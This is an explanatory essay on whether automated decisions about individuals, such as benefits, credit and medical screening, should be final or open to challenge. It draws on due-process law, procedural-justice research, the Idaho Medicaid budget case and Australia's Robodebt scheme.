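# Should AI decisions be final or open to challenge by the people they affect?

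## What it means for an AI decision to be final or open to challenge

Organisations use AI systems to make or shape decisions about individual people, such as whether a bank lends to them, an employer interviews them, an insurer pays for their treatment or a platform removes their post. A decision is final when nobody has the power to change it afterwards. It is open to challenge when the person it concerns (the decision subject) can ask someone to reconsider it and the request can change the result. Several arrangements fall between the two, with staff at the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) holding some of the power to correct the decision.

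The question of whether people can challenge automated decisions is older than machine learning. In the 1960s, banks began using computers to estimate which borrowers would default, and US legislators responded with a law that gave people access to their credit reports and rights over them (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, *Challenging the Machine*, 2024). The European Union's data protection law later added a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. In 2019, an Australian government discussion paper proposed "contestability" as one of eight principles for AI. Lyons, Velloso and Miller reviewed the 116 published responses in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) and found that 65 touched on the subject, with no agreement about what contestability was. Some respondents treated it as a right in itself, others as a tool for securing fairness or accountability.

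People use the same few words for different things, so an invented example helps. A woman applies to a benefits agency for help with her rent. The agency pays people who earn less than $2,000 a month. Its AI system estimates from employers' records that she earns $2,600 and refuses her application. She says she earns $1,700 and believes the records still include $900 from a second job she left in the spring.

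### Override, challenge, recourse and opting out

An override happens when someone at the deployer changes the AI's output. For example, a caseworker might notice the old job while checking files and turn the refusal into an approval. The claimant may not have asked for the change or even know about it. A caseworker could also turn an approval into a refusal.

She might instead write to the agency, enclose the letter that ended her second job, and ask it to reconsider. This is a challenge, which some writers call an appeal or a contest. If she succeeds, a member of staff will probably correct the decision by overriding the system, which is one reason people confuse challenges with overrides. But a challenge is started by her, and the agency owes her an answer.

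She could instead cut her hours. This would be recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances to get a better result next time. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish recourse, which presumes the decision is valid, from a challenge, which starts from the possibility that it is wrong. Software that treated the $2,600 as correct would advise the claimant to earn a little over $600 less a month. If she followed that advice, she would be living on less than $1,100 to qualify for help she already qualified for.

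Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, drafted a refusal notice meant to cover both possibilities. It lists the changes to the applicant's profile that would have led to approval. Applicants who think their profile should already look like that can appeal to a named authority, and others have until a set date to make the changes and reapply. This would work well for the claimant, because a record can get a person's income wrong and the person can also change it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, doubt that it works in general. Recourse advice has to be about things people can change, but someone who suspects discrimination needs to know whether the result would have been different if their race or age had been different. They add that recourse assumes cooperation, whereas a challenge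 is adversarial, and a deployer may have good reasons of its own for not helping people find its mistakes.

(The vocabulary is not settled. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also use "recourse" in a wider sense that takes in appeals, and the Australian discussion paper used "recourse mechanisms" to mean avenues for appeal.)

To opt out, the claimant ticks a box before any decision is made, and a person handles her application. Landau and colleagues counted twelve US states that had laws on automated "profiling" by March 2024. These laws generally let consumers opt out, but none let people challenge the accuracy of an automated decision. Under California's newer rules, according to the National Law Review, a business may be able to skip the opt-out in some circumstances if it offers an appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can reverse the decision. An appeal would help the claimant much more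 than opting out, because an official who processes her form by hand may well look up the same record and read $2,600.

### Who has the last word

How much any of this helps her depends on who holds final-decision authority, the power to settle a case so that no one else can change the result. The table is ordered from the most authority for the AI to the least.

| Arrangement | What happens to the claimant | Who has the last word |
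|---|---|---|
| The AI decides and nothing can change the result | The refusal stands, whatever she can prove | The AI |
| The AI decides and only audits follow | The refusal stands; auditors may discover the out-of-date job records and have the agency fix the system | The AI in her case; the auditors and the agency on how the system treats later applicants |
| The AI decides and a human reviews on request | The refusal stands unless she asks for a review | The AI if she stays silent; the reviewer if she does not |
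| The AI recommends and a human decides | A caseworker sees a recommendation to refuse, and accepts or rejects it | The caseworker |
| A human decides and the AI checks | A caseworker works out her income; the AI flags any mismatch with the record | The caseworker, who may ignore the flag |

Specialists usually classify such arrangements by the human's position relative to the decision loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard definitions: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews performance in aggregate. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think this classification obscures the most important distinction, and they propose a causal test based on whether the system would produce a decision if the human did nothing. They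 call the human a "gate" if no decision would follow, and a "switch" if the process would run by itself unless the human diverted it. A widely used scale of automation places "the computer acts if the human approves" one step away from "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time", which suggests a small difference of degree, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between them. If the caseworker goes on holiday, the claimant gets no decision when the caseworker is a gate and a refusal when the caseworker is a switch.

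Audits give her less protection than the word suggests. By the time the auditors read the logs, her refusal has taken effect, and they can change only the system's future behaviour. But Baum and Laux point out that timing alone doesn't determine whether a check protects her. If the agency holds every refusal until a weekly check and sends the letters afterwards, the checker can still stop hers, so the check is a real safeguard for her however slow it is.

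When review happens only on request, the AI's decision is final in every case that nobody challenges, which may be nearly all of them or rather few. Who reviews the decision also matters. The Australian responses that Lyons and colleagues studied divided between internal review, by the body that made the decision, and external review, by a tribunal, ombudsman or court. If an external reviewer can reverse the refusal, the agency no longer has the final say.

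Real systems often mix these levels. The agency's AI might calculate income with no human involved, then pass the figure to a caseworker who decides on eligibility. The claimant's problem would then lie in the step that no person checked. The table ranks only the AI's authority, not how easily she can get a mistake corrected. If the agency hears no appeals, a caseworker's refusal is as final for her as a machine's.

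### When the human decision exists only on paper

A human can issue a final decision without having any discretion over it. Landau and colleagues give the example of a lender whose rule permits loans only to people with credit scores above 580. An automated system gives an applicant a score of 580, and a loan officer applies the rule and refuses the loan. Any other officer applying the rule, or a line of code, would have produced the same refusal. Landau and colleagues conclude that the algorithm effectively made the decision, and that contestability requirements should therefore cover systems that merely support human decisions. The EU's highest court moved in a similar direction in its SCHUFA judgment, which held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

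The loan officer is still a gate by Baum and Laux's test, because no refusal goes out without the officer. They say that even a routine sign-off counts if the decision cannot take effect without it. They argue that the right causal position is typically necessary for real oversight but not sufficient, because the human also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it.

In the lender's case, a written rule removed discretion, but working conditions can do the same without a rule. Suppose the benefits agency allows its caseworkers to reject the AI's recommendation, but shows them only the word "refuse" and the figure $2,600, and ranks them by files closed per day. A caseworker who phoned the claimant's former employer would fall in the ranking, even though the agency allows the call. The likely result is rubber-stamping, where people approve AI outputs without independent judgement.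 To avoid this, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says overseers must know they may override the system, have training that includes cases where it was wrong, be able to see its confidence and limits when they decide, and not have their careers suffer for disagreeing under a throughput target.

The credit-score example shows that the lender can't claim the officer protects anyone, but none of this makes a fixed cut-off wrong. The agency's $2,000 limit is also a fixed cut-off, and a conscientious official would apply it just as strictly.

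### What a challenge can dispute

The claimant disputes the data, which is probably the easiest ground for a challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues mention ordinary sources of such errors, including a change of employment, duplicate entries in a credit history, and public records that belong to someone else with the same name. They also explain why a deployer should find this kind of challenge hard to resist. If she proves that her true income is $1,700, and the agency's own system would approve a person with $1,700, the agency can maintain its refusal only by doubting the model it relies on.

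If the facts were slightly different, she would have to dispute the system's reasoning. For example, if $2,600 did reach her account this month, but $900 of it was a one-time payment of back wages that the system counted as regular income, the conclusion would be wrong even though every entry in the record was accurate.

A challenge to the rule goes further, because the system may have worked just as its designers intended. Landau and colleagues give the example of software that assesses the legal standard of "medical necessity" using a fixed set of factors. They insist that a patient must be free to prove necessity by factors the software left out. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a shorter article from the same workshop, describes a participant with severe physical disabilities who spoke about the difficulty of challenging Idaho's Medicaid agency after it adopted an automated process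 for assessing need. But an individual appeal is a poor way to argue that a $2,000 limit is simply too low, because the claimant's disagreement is with whoever set the limit.

She might also object to the agency using AI for this purpose at all. The Australian proposal would have let people challenge the "use or output" of an algorithm, and many respondents wanted to add its design, including its training data and decision rules, though some admitted that individuals would struggle to make such a case. Huang and Grote would treat this as a separate question of justification, partly because the burden of proof falls on different people. A decision subject has to find the error in her own case, but developers and deployers have to show that a model is reliable enough to use on a whole population. Groups may be better placed than individuals to raise such broad objections. *Two Means to an End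 Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes individual from collective contestation, based on interviews with 14 experts in the regulation and design of AI that used a French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm as a test case.

One kind of error doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings. Landau and colleagues note that a probabilistic tool makes some errors even when everything is done perfectly. A system that predicts fraud, for example, will misjudge some people even when its data are clean and its rule is sensible. A person misjudged this way has no faulty step to point to, so she can only offer further evidence that the prediction is wrong in her case.

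### A narrow and a broad sense of contestability

Contestability has a narrow sense and a broad one. Landau and colleagues use the narrow sense, "the ability to effectively challenge a decision", which concerns what a person can do after a decision has gone against them. Huang and Grote narrow it further, to the information that person would need to demand that the deployer revoke the decision. The broad sense comes from design research. Alfrink and colleagues' 2023 account, which Huang and Grote contrast with their own, includes general protection against illegitimate and unjust decision-making, through human intervention within a procedural relationship between decision subjects and the people who control the system. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, by Yurrita Semperena, likewise describes contestability as a property that keeps AI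 systems open to human intervention throughout their lifecycles. In this broad sense, contestability includes a claimant's appeal, a caseworker's override, and a consultation with tenants before an agency buys the software.

From here on, "contestability" means the property of a decision process that lets affected people challenge its results effectively. The broader sense has some merit, because an appeal comes after the harm, and involving affected people in the design might have prevented both the harm and the appeal. But it would also let an agency call its system contestable on the basis of its audits and consultations, even if claimants had nobody to appeal to. Design still matters under the narrow sense, because an agency that doesn't record which version of the model it used to refuse a claim cannot reproduce the decision when the claimant disputes it.

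An address for complaints is not enough to make a decision "effectively" open to challenge. A decision passes the practical test in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) if the affected person can find out where to take a challenge, someone impartial looks at the case again without long delay, and the reasons and remedy that follow make sense in publicly declared terms. The definition must also cover decisions that a human made with an AI's help. Huang and Grote set those aside to keep their analysis simple, but if the definition excluded them, the lender with the 580 cut-off could avoid it by employing a loan officer.

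People tend to take one of three positions on cases like the claimant's. Supporters of a right to challenge think she must be able to make the agency reconsider its refusal of her claim, whether a person or an AI made the decision. Those who want a human to have the final say think an official must have real power over the outcome and be accountable for it, whether or not she complains. Those who would let the AI's decision stand think that reopening a system's decisions does more harm than good when it decides better than the people who would correct it.

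## The case for a right to challenge

Supporters of a right to challenge give four reasons for it. A challenge may correct a mistake, it is part of a fair procedure, it shows the benefits claimant the respect a person is owed, and it stops the agency from holding unchecked power over her. If the agency's AI system made fewer mistakes than any official who might review its decisions, the first reason would be weaker, and the case for a right to challenge would depend much more on the other three.

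### Correcting errors

A benefits claimant may know something the agency doesn't, such as that she left her second job in the spring. She also has the strongest reason to look for a mistake, because she is the one who loses rent money. Her challenge may help other people too, since Landau and colleagues point out that contesting one decision can uncover an error that runs through the whole system. They recommend that agencies treat a high rate of challenges as a possible sign that a system needs redesigning or scrapping.

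This argument is weaker when the AI is more accurate than its reviewers. In a hypothetical case, the system refuses 1,000 people, 20 of them wrongly, and all 1,000 ask for a review. A reviewer who rereads the same files and misjudges one case in ten corrects 18 of the 20 wrong refusals but also reverses 98 of the 980 correct ones. The reviews raise the number of mistakes from 20 to 100.

That calculation assumes that the reviewer sees only what the AI saw. If the claimant sends the letter that ended her second job, the reviewer doesn't need to be better than the AI at estimating incomes, because the letter shows that the job ended. The agency could also give the letter to the AI and run the case again. So even when the AI is better than the reviewer, the argument supports a right to submit evidence and get a fresh decision, but it gives little reason for a human to make that decision.

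Developers measure a system's accuracy against a target, such as what caseworkers decided in the past or what a written rule requires. If the target is wrong, even a perfectly accurate system can treat people unlawfully, and better predictions won't resolve a complaint about the target.

### Fair procedure

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria by which people judge whether a procedure is fair. One was "correctability", the opportunity to modify or reverse decisions. The others were accuracy, consistency, freedom from bias, representation of the people affected and ethical conduct. By these criteria, a very accurate AI would not meet the correctability criterion if nobody could reopen its decisions.

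In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker distinguished control over a decision from control over the process, such as choosing what evidence to present. Participants in their simulated disputes tended to prefer procedures that left the decision to a third party but let the disputants present their own case. Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted to speak mostly because it helped them get a fair result. If that were the whole explanation, people would have little reason to complain about an AI that reached the right result without hearing from anyone.

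An experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) suggests that people value being heard even when it can't change the decision. Some students could comment on the goals set for a task only after the experimenter had fixed them. They still judged the procedure fairer than students who had no chance to comment, though less fair than students who spoke beforehand. Tom Tyler surveyed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts, and found that their views of an authority depended heavily on whether they thought it had treated them fairly, not just on whether they had won.

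*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* applies Tyler's work to AI. People accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when they get reasons they can follow and signs that the authority is neutral and has listened. Without these, an accurate decision can look arbitrary. The article mainly compares AI with social media companies, which gave people far more ways to speak and organise but still faced a public dispute over their right to set the rules.

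The argument from fair procedure therefore still holds fairly well if AI becomes more accurate. Its weakness is instead that it concerns what people will accept. An agency could exploit this by offering sympathetic hearings that never change a decision, and the 1990 experiment suggests that some people would feel better for them. To rule out such hearings, supporters have to insist that a challenge can change the result, and they need a reason for this that doesn't depend on how claimants feel.

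### Dignity and due process

US constitutional law offers a precedent for a right to challenge. New York City stopped John Kelly's welfare payments without a full hearing, and Kelly and others sued. As Columbia University's *Contestability and law* recounts, the Supreme Court ruled in their favor in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The Court required a hearing before payments stopped, at which recipients could speak for themselves and question the evidence against them. It also said that the hearing had to suit the capacities and circumstances of the people being heard. Landau and colleagues quote this passage to support notices that claimants can understand.

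The Court's reasoning in *Goldberg* was partly about errors, since a recipient whom the city cut off by mistake might have nothing to live on while waiting for a later hearing. A more accurate AI would weaken this argument, especially since the Court later made the risk of error one factor in deciding how much process a person is due (*Mathews v. Eldridge*, 1976). But in *Goldberg* the Court also linked public assistance to the dignity of its recipients. On that view, the government owes the recipient a justification, and she is entitled to answer it, because the decision is about her life.

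The legal scholar Danielle Citron extended this tradition to software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). The law traditionally separates making a general rule, when the public may get notice and a chance to comment, from applying it to one person, who may get a hearing. Citron argued that automation merges the two. A programmer who translates a policy into code can change the policy by accident, and the software then applies the changed version to thousands of people who have had neither a chance to comment nor a hearing. Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules. Applying those rules more accurately would not have corrected them. Citron's proposed remedies included a record of the rules applied in each case and a duty on hearing officers to explain how far they had relied on the computer.

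In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) extended the argument beyond government to private companies. US proposals at the time relied mostly on measures aimed at whole systems, such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban also wanted individuals to have a right to contest decisions, modelled on due process. In their scheme, as summarised in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), such rights vary in two ways. A law can set out the procedure in advance, including notices and deadlines, or it can establish only that people may contest a decision and leave the details for later. It can also specify the grounds on which a challenge should succeed, or leave them undefined. If a law sets neither procedure nor grounds, the deployer may be left to design the process for challenging its own decisions.

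Dignity might still require a right to challenge even if the AI were better than every reviewer. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025), which considers AI that assists judges, distinguishes theories that value a litigant's challenge because it corrects errors from theories that value it in itself, as respect for the litigant as a rational agent or as a member of a community. The paper also discusses whether courts should use a more interpretable system even if it is less accurate. Someone who cares only about errors would choose that system only if the extra corrections outweighed the extra mistakes, whereas someone who cares about dignity might accept more errors overall.

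Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain is hard to defend to the person who bears the loss. If an agency did this and a claimant lost her rent money as a result, it would be odd to tell her that the choice showed her greater respect. Dignity supports a right to be given reasons and to reply, however good the AI becomes, but it is a much weaker argument for putting a worse decision-maker in charge.

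### Idaho's Medicaid budget tool

*K.W. v. Armstrong* shows what due process can achieve when a deployer conceals how its system works. Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for health care and support for people on low incomes or with disabilities, gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly care budget. The state calculated these budgets with a statistical formula in a spreadsheet, built from past records. In 2011 many people's budgets fell. Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, later described cuts of 20 or 30 percent.

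The state's notices gave people a lower figure without properly explaining the drop. When the lawyers asked for the formula, officials refused, calling it a trade secret. The plaintiffs sued in 2012, and the court made the state disclose the formula. The case became a class action on behalf of about 4,000 people.

Disclosure let experts examine how the state had built the tool. According to Eppink, its developers had thrown out about two-thirds of the historical records because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense, and fitted the formula to the rest. In March 2016 the federal district court held that the state had violated the participants' right to due process and required improvements to both the tool and the appeals process.

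People in Idaho could appeal throughout this period. But a person who knows only that her budget has fallen can argue that she needs more care, not that the formula is bad. Lawyers found the fault by obtaining the formula and examining how it was built, which few individuals could have done alone. Landau and colleagues would bar contractors from using trade secrecy to obstruct challenges, which would address part of this problem in advance.

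The tool was much simpler than current AI, but as in machine learning, its developers derived the formula from past data. The case is good evidence that errors in such data can affect thousands of decisions without being noticed. It gives less support for a right to challenge decisions made by an accurate system, because the tool before the court was unreliable.

### Freedom from arbitrary power

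The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the argument that depends least on decisions being wrong. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still not free, because the slave lives at the mercy of someone who could interfere at any time. Pettit calls this condition domination and defines freedom as its absence, whereas one common view defines freedom as the absence of interference.

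Governments must interfere with people, if only to collect taxes. Pettit thinks they can do so without dominating anyone, provided the people affected can effectively contest what is done to them. That requires public reasons that people can dispute, a channel for objections, and a forum that can rule against the government. If a benefits agency may refuse a claimant based on its AI system's output, and she can do nothing about it, she is at the agency's mercy even if the system is always right, just as a slave is still at the mercy of a kind master.

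Pettit's argument therefore holds up better than the others on the accuracy test, but it may justify less than supporters of a right to challenge want. The agency, not its software, holds the power, and people can contest that power through elections, courts and campaigns as well as individual appeals. Freedom may not require a hearing over every refused loan. A rejected borrower may be able to try another lender, whereas the claimant has only one benefits agency. The argument is strongest where the deployer is powerful, the decision is serious and the person can't go elsewhere.

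### Robodebt

All of those conditions held in Australia between July 2015 and November 2019, when the federal government ran an automated debt-recovery programme that became known as Robodebt. Australian law based benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, but the programme took the person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights, and compared the result with what they had reported.

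Suppose a casual worker earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The programme would average the earnings over the year's 26 fortnights and flag A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits. It would then send the worker a letter asking for an explanation. If the worker didn't reply or the explanation was inadequate, the programme would treat the average as actual income and demand repayment.

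In late 2014, before the programme began, government lawyers questioned whether averaging was consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). By the end of 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, as LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports.

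Some recipients challenged their debts and won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace an agency's decision with its own, had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions by the end of May 2017. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) found that the government could have avoided much of the harm by following those decisions or by appealing so that a court could settle the law, but it did neither. One tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against the scheme five times in 2017. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that these cases were in the tribunal's first tier, where hearings are private and decisions unpublished, so other recipients couldn't learn from them.

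The department did not learn from them either. The official who ran its internal reviews told the later inquiry that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), the inquiry found that neither of the two departments involved had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions and raising important ones with senior staff.

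The Ombudsman's own office had also failed to stop the scheme. It investigated in 2017 and concluded in April that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. In November the government conceded a test case, *Amato*, and lawyers filed a class action. By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) gives these figures and also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. The government agreed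 to refund the money and paid A$112 million in a 2021 settlement. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, then uncovered thousands of internal documents. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about it, and in June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million.

Robodebt used no machine learning, and a clerk with a calculator could have produced the same debts. It is therefore not evidence of how often modern AI makes mistakes, or of whether people would do better. A capable AI might have noticed that casual workers' incomes vary, or it might have averaged them as instructed. Humans chose the method and kept it after lawyers and the tribunal had objected.

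The lessons of Robodebt for AI concern its scale and how the institution behaved. Automation let the government make the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times, while the tribunal corrected it one person at a time. Robodebt is an awkward example for supporters of a right to challenge, because Australians already had one. They could take their case to an independent tribunal with binding powers, but the agency could lose there and still treat everyone else as before. On Pettit's account, the tribunal could rule against the agency in a single case but could not effectively control its power.

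The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies alert senior officials to important tribunal rulings, that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-tier decisions, and that departments open the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts. Agencies may still not follow tribunal rulings. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the Department of Social Services said in October 2024 that it would review a different group of debts using its own reading of the law instead of the one in an August tribunal ruling that had cast doubt on its method.

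### The burden on the person harmed

Robodebt also illustrates the main objection to a right to challenge, which is that the person harmed has to do the work. The government asserted a debt, and the recipient had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. The Federal Court of Australia noted that many recipients were vulnerable and poorly equipped to dispute the alleged debts. Landau and colleagues describe similar obstacles in the United States, where many people can't afford a lawyer, free legal services are scarce, and an appeal can mean confusing forms and time away from work or children. If most people give up, the deployer can leave its mistakes uncorrected with little consequence.

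One reply is to move the burden of proof to the AI's operator. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator should have to show that a decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms. This would have made a large difference in Australia, because the government often had no evidence of what a person had earned in a given fortnight. The benefits claimant would only have to say that her second job had ended, and the agency would have to check with the employer. She would still have to know that the job was the problem, and Almada warns in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) that people may lack the information they need to use their rights.

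A rule can also make the deployer bear the cost of delay. *Goldberg* did this by requiring the hearing before the payments stopped. Kaminski and Urban examine another model, the US Fair Credit Billing Act, which lets a cardholder who disputes a charge in time withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the benefits agency generally stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it. People with hopeless cases can use such rules to put off paying, but the rules remove the deployer's incentive to be slow.

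Other people can help someone challenge a decision. An advocate can write the appeal, and a group can bring one case about a fault that affects all its members. Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, call for the law to recognise forms of a group right to contest AI systems. In its first settlement, the Robodebt class action won compensation for about 394,000 people, most of whom could never have sued alone. But the Federal Court of Australia doubted that anyone could have brought the case without a law firm that agreed to be paid only if it won. The lawyers also filed it more than four years after the scheme began.

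Group challenges also work best against errors that many people share. If the claimant's old job is still on file because her former employer forgot to send a form, there may be no group for her to join. And none of these replies helps someone who doesn't realise the decision is wrong, or who is too ill or frightened to object. To protect that person, someone else has to look for the mistake.

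## The case for a human who has the last word and answers for the decision

Some people want an official to have real power over the benefits claimant's case even if she never objects. A right to challenge doesn't guarantee this, because an agency could honour it by having a second AI system reread her file. She could also have a caseworker with complete authority over her case and still have no right to appeal.

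Human review matters most for mistakes that nobody will complain about. If a screening programme wrongly tells a patient that she doesn't have tuberculosis, she has no reason to challenge the result. Supporters of this position want a person to check such results, have the power to change them, and be required to answer for them afterwards.

### Cases that no rule foresaw

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and found that the formulas nearly always did at least as well. He also described a situation in which a person should ignore the formula. A formula based on a professor's past habits might give a 90 percent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning can make a better prediction. The formula leaves out broken legs because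 they are too rare to show up in the data.

Supporters of human authority often cite Meehl's broken-leg example, but in 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many such exceptions, and so make more bad corrections than good ones. The example shows only that an override can sometimes improve a decision.

As a point about prediction, the broken-leg argument also gets weaker as AI systems take in more of what a person would notice. Meehl's formula took a fixed list of inputs, whereas a current AI system can read a caseworker's notes and will probably make sensible use of a plaster cast if the notes mention one. A caseworker who meets the claimant may still learn things that no record contains, but so might an AI system that interviews her.

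Some unforeseen cases have little to do with prediction. Suppose the claimant's former employer paid her $900 by mistake and she has to return it. By the letter of the rule, her income this month is still $2,600. Someone has to decide whether the people who wrote the $2,000 limit would have wanted it to apply here. Aristotle called correcting a rule in this way equity. An AI system might reason about the case as well as any official. But departing from a public rule is an exercise of public power, and supporters of a human last word think only someone the public can hold to account should do that.

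### Individual justice

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) identifies individual justice as an idea behind many of these arguments. It requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal. A statistical model has to generalise, because its output about the claimant is based only on what was true of people with similar records.

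Caseworkers generalise too, and one with twenty years' experience may do it without noticing. The argument depends only on a human being able to stop and consider a claimant individually. But the more freely caseworkers do this, the more likely two people with the same income are to get different answers, and Binns accepts that individual justice has to be weighed against consistency and non-discrimination.

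He also warns that applying human judgement unevenly can create its own inequities. For example, an understaffed agency might send caseworkers only the claims its AI system is unsure about. If the system wrongly refused a claim with high confidence, the claimant would never get individual attention, even though she may need it most.

### A judge who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgement on democratic grounds. They think a person's judge should be someone who could, in other circumstances, be the one judged, a condition they call role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict lives under the same criminal law as the defendant and may one day face a jury, so the verdict is a form of self-rule. An AI system would fail this test however accurate it became,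 because it cannot go to prison. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once it also puts robots on trial.

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) call this a reason to keep human judgement in some areas even if machines become better in every utilitarian sense. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

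Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is only a means to ends that a society with AI judges might achieve in other ways. For instance, if the purpose is to stop people from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves, it may be enough that the legislators who adopt an AI judge are also bound by its rulings.

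The argument suits juries better than most of the offices where AI systems now make decisions. Courts draw jurors from the general public, but a salaried caseworker may never have needed help with the rent, and would satisfy role-reversibility only in the weak sense that anyone might become poor. Some people also don't want officials to show mercy. Kant thought that showing mercy to offenders was, with narrow exceptions, a grave injustice, and if a benefits agency's caseworkers waived the income limit for people they pitied, those people's neighbours would soon complain.

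### Reasons, and someone to stand behind them

Some legal scholars think the method of reaching a decision doesn't matter. Eugene Volokh would in principle let AI replace judges if a panel of expert lawyers found its written opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, disagrees. He focuses on appeal judges and on the consistent application of existing law, the value that AI seems best placed to serve.

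Tasioulas argues that a ruling should be correct and should also result from applying the law. He gives the example of Lex Machina, a system that apparently predicts the results of US patent cases more accurately than patent lawyers do, from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. A court could in theory let it decide cases and have a second program write a sound legal opinion for each result. The litigants would then get good reasons that had played no part in the decision. Current language models write much better legal opinions than the systems Tasioulas had in mind, which helps with Volokh's test but doesn't answer this objection. A version of the objection also applies to human judges, since people often misreport the causes of their own choices.

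His other point is harder to address with better technology. A human judge commits to following the law and to a particular ruling as what the law requires, and so can take responsibility for that ruling. Tasioulas calls this answerability. He thinks it has value in itself, because a litigant who loses and thinks the judge was badly wrong may still value that someone considered the law and stood behind the result. He does not conclude that AI should never judge, since other considerations may outweigh answerability in some settings. Verfassungsblog's *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (2025) takes a stricter view of courts that hear human rights cases. It calls full automation of decisions "never appropriate" and recommends tools whose advice the human judges are free to reject.

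Few decisions about individuals reach an appeal court. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, applies a related argument to doctors, insurers and trial judges. She defends the right to a human decision, which Tasioulas and the legal scholar Aziz Huq have also proposed. When an insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, she argues, the patient deserves to have the decision made and communicated by someone who appreciates what it means for that patient's life. She thinks this holds even if every human expert would have agreed with the AI. She also thinks that people who hand over such decisions damage themselves by losing the capacity to take responsibility for one another. She limits the right to some high-stakes cases and would leave its boundaries to public debate.

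Her argument depends on a human who actually weighs each case. An insurance doctor who spends a few seconds on each refusal carries almost no moral weight, and a patient who learned of this might feel more insulted than if a machine had decided openly. If the argument is right, the human needs a good deal of time, and a deployer that won't pay for it can't claim the moral benefit.

### Tuberculosis screening in Tanzania

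Tanzania has one of the world's highest rates of tuberculosis and few radiologists. Its screening programmes have used software that reads chest X-rays, partly because it can work at remote sites with no trained reader. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) reports that a patient may be sent for more tests or sent home on the software's classification alone. Nobody tells patients that software read the image, and they have no formal way to ask for a clinician's opinion.

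In August 2026 Brown and Yamoah proposed that no autonomous diagnostic system should produce a clinical outcome that is "final and unreviewable". A patient or clinician would be able to request review by a human professional before anyone acted on the result. Health authorities would refuse to buy any system without this safeguard, however well it performed. A study at three Zambian health facilities between 2021 and 2023 found that AI could match radiologists at reading chest X-rays. But Brown and Yamoah argue that making a system more accurate doesn't let patients know who made the decision or give them anyone to ask. They offer their principles as hypotheses for future research.

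The proposal is halfway between a right to challenge and a human last word, because review happens only on request. This works reasonably well for a patient with a false alarm, who has good reason to ask and whose follow-up tests may correct the error anyway. But a patient with active tuberculosis whom the software has cleared will probably not ask for a review, and may infect her family.

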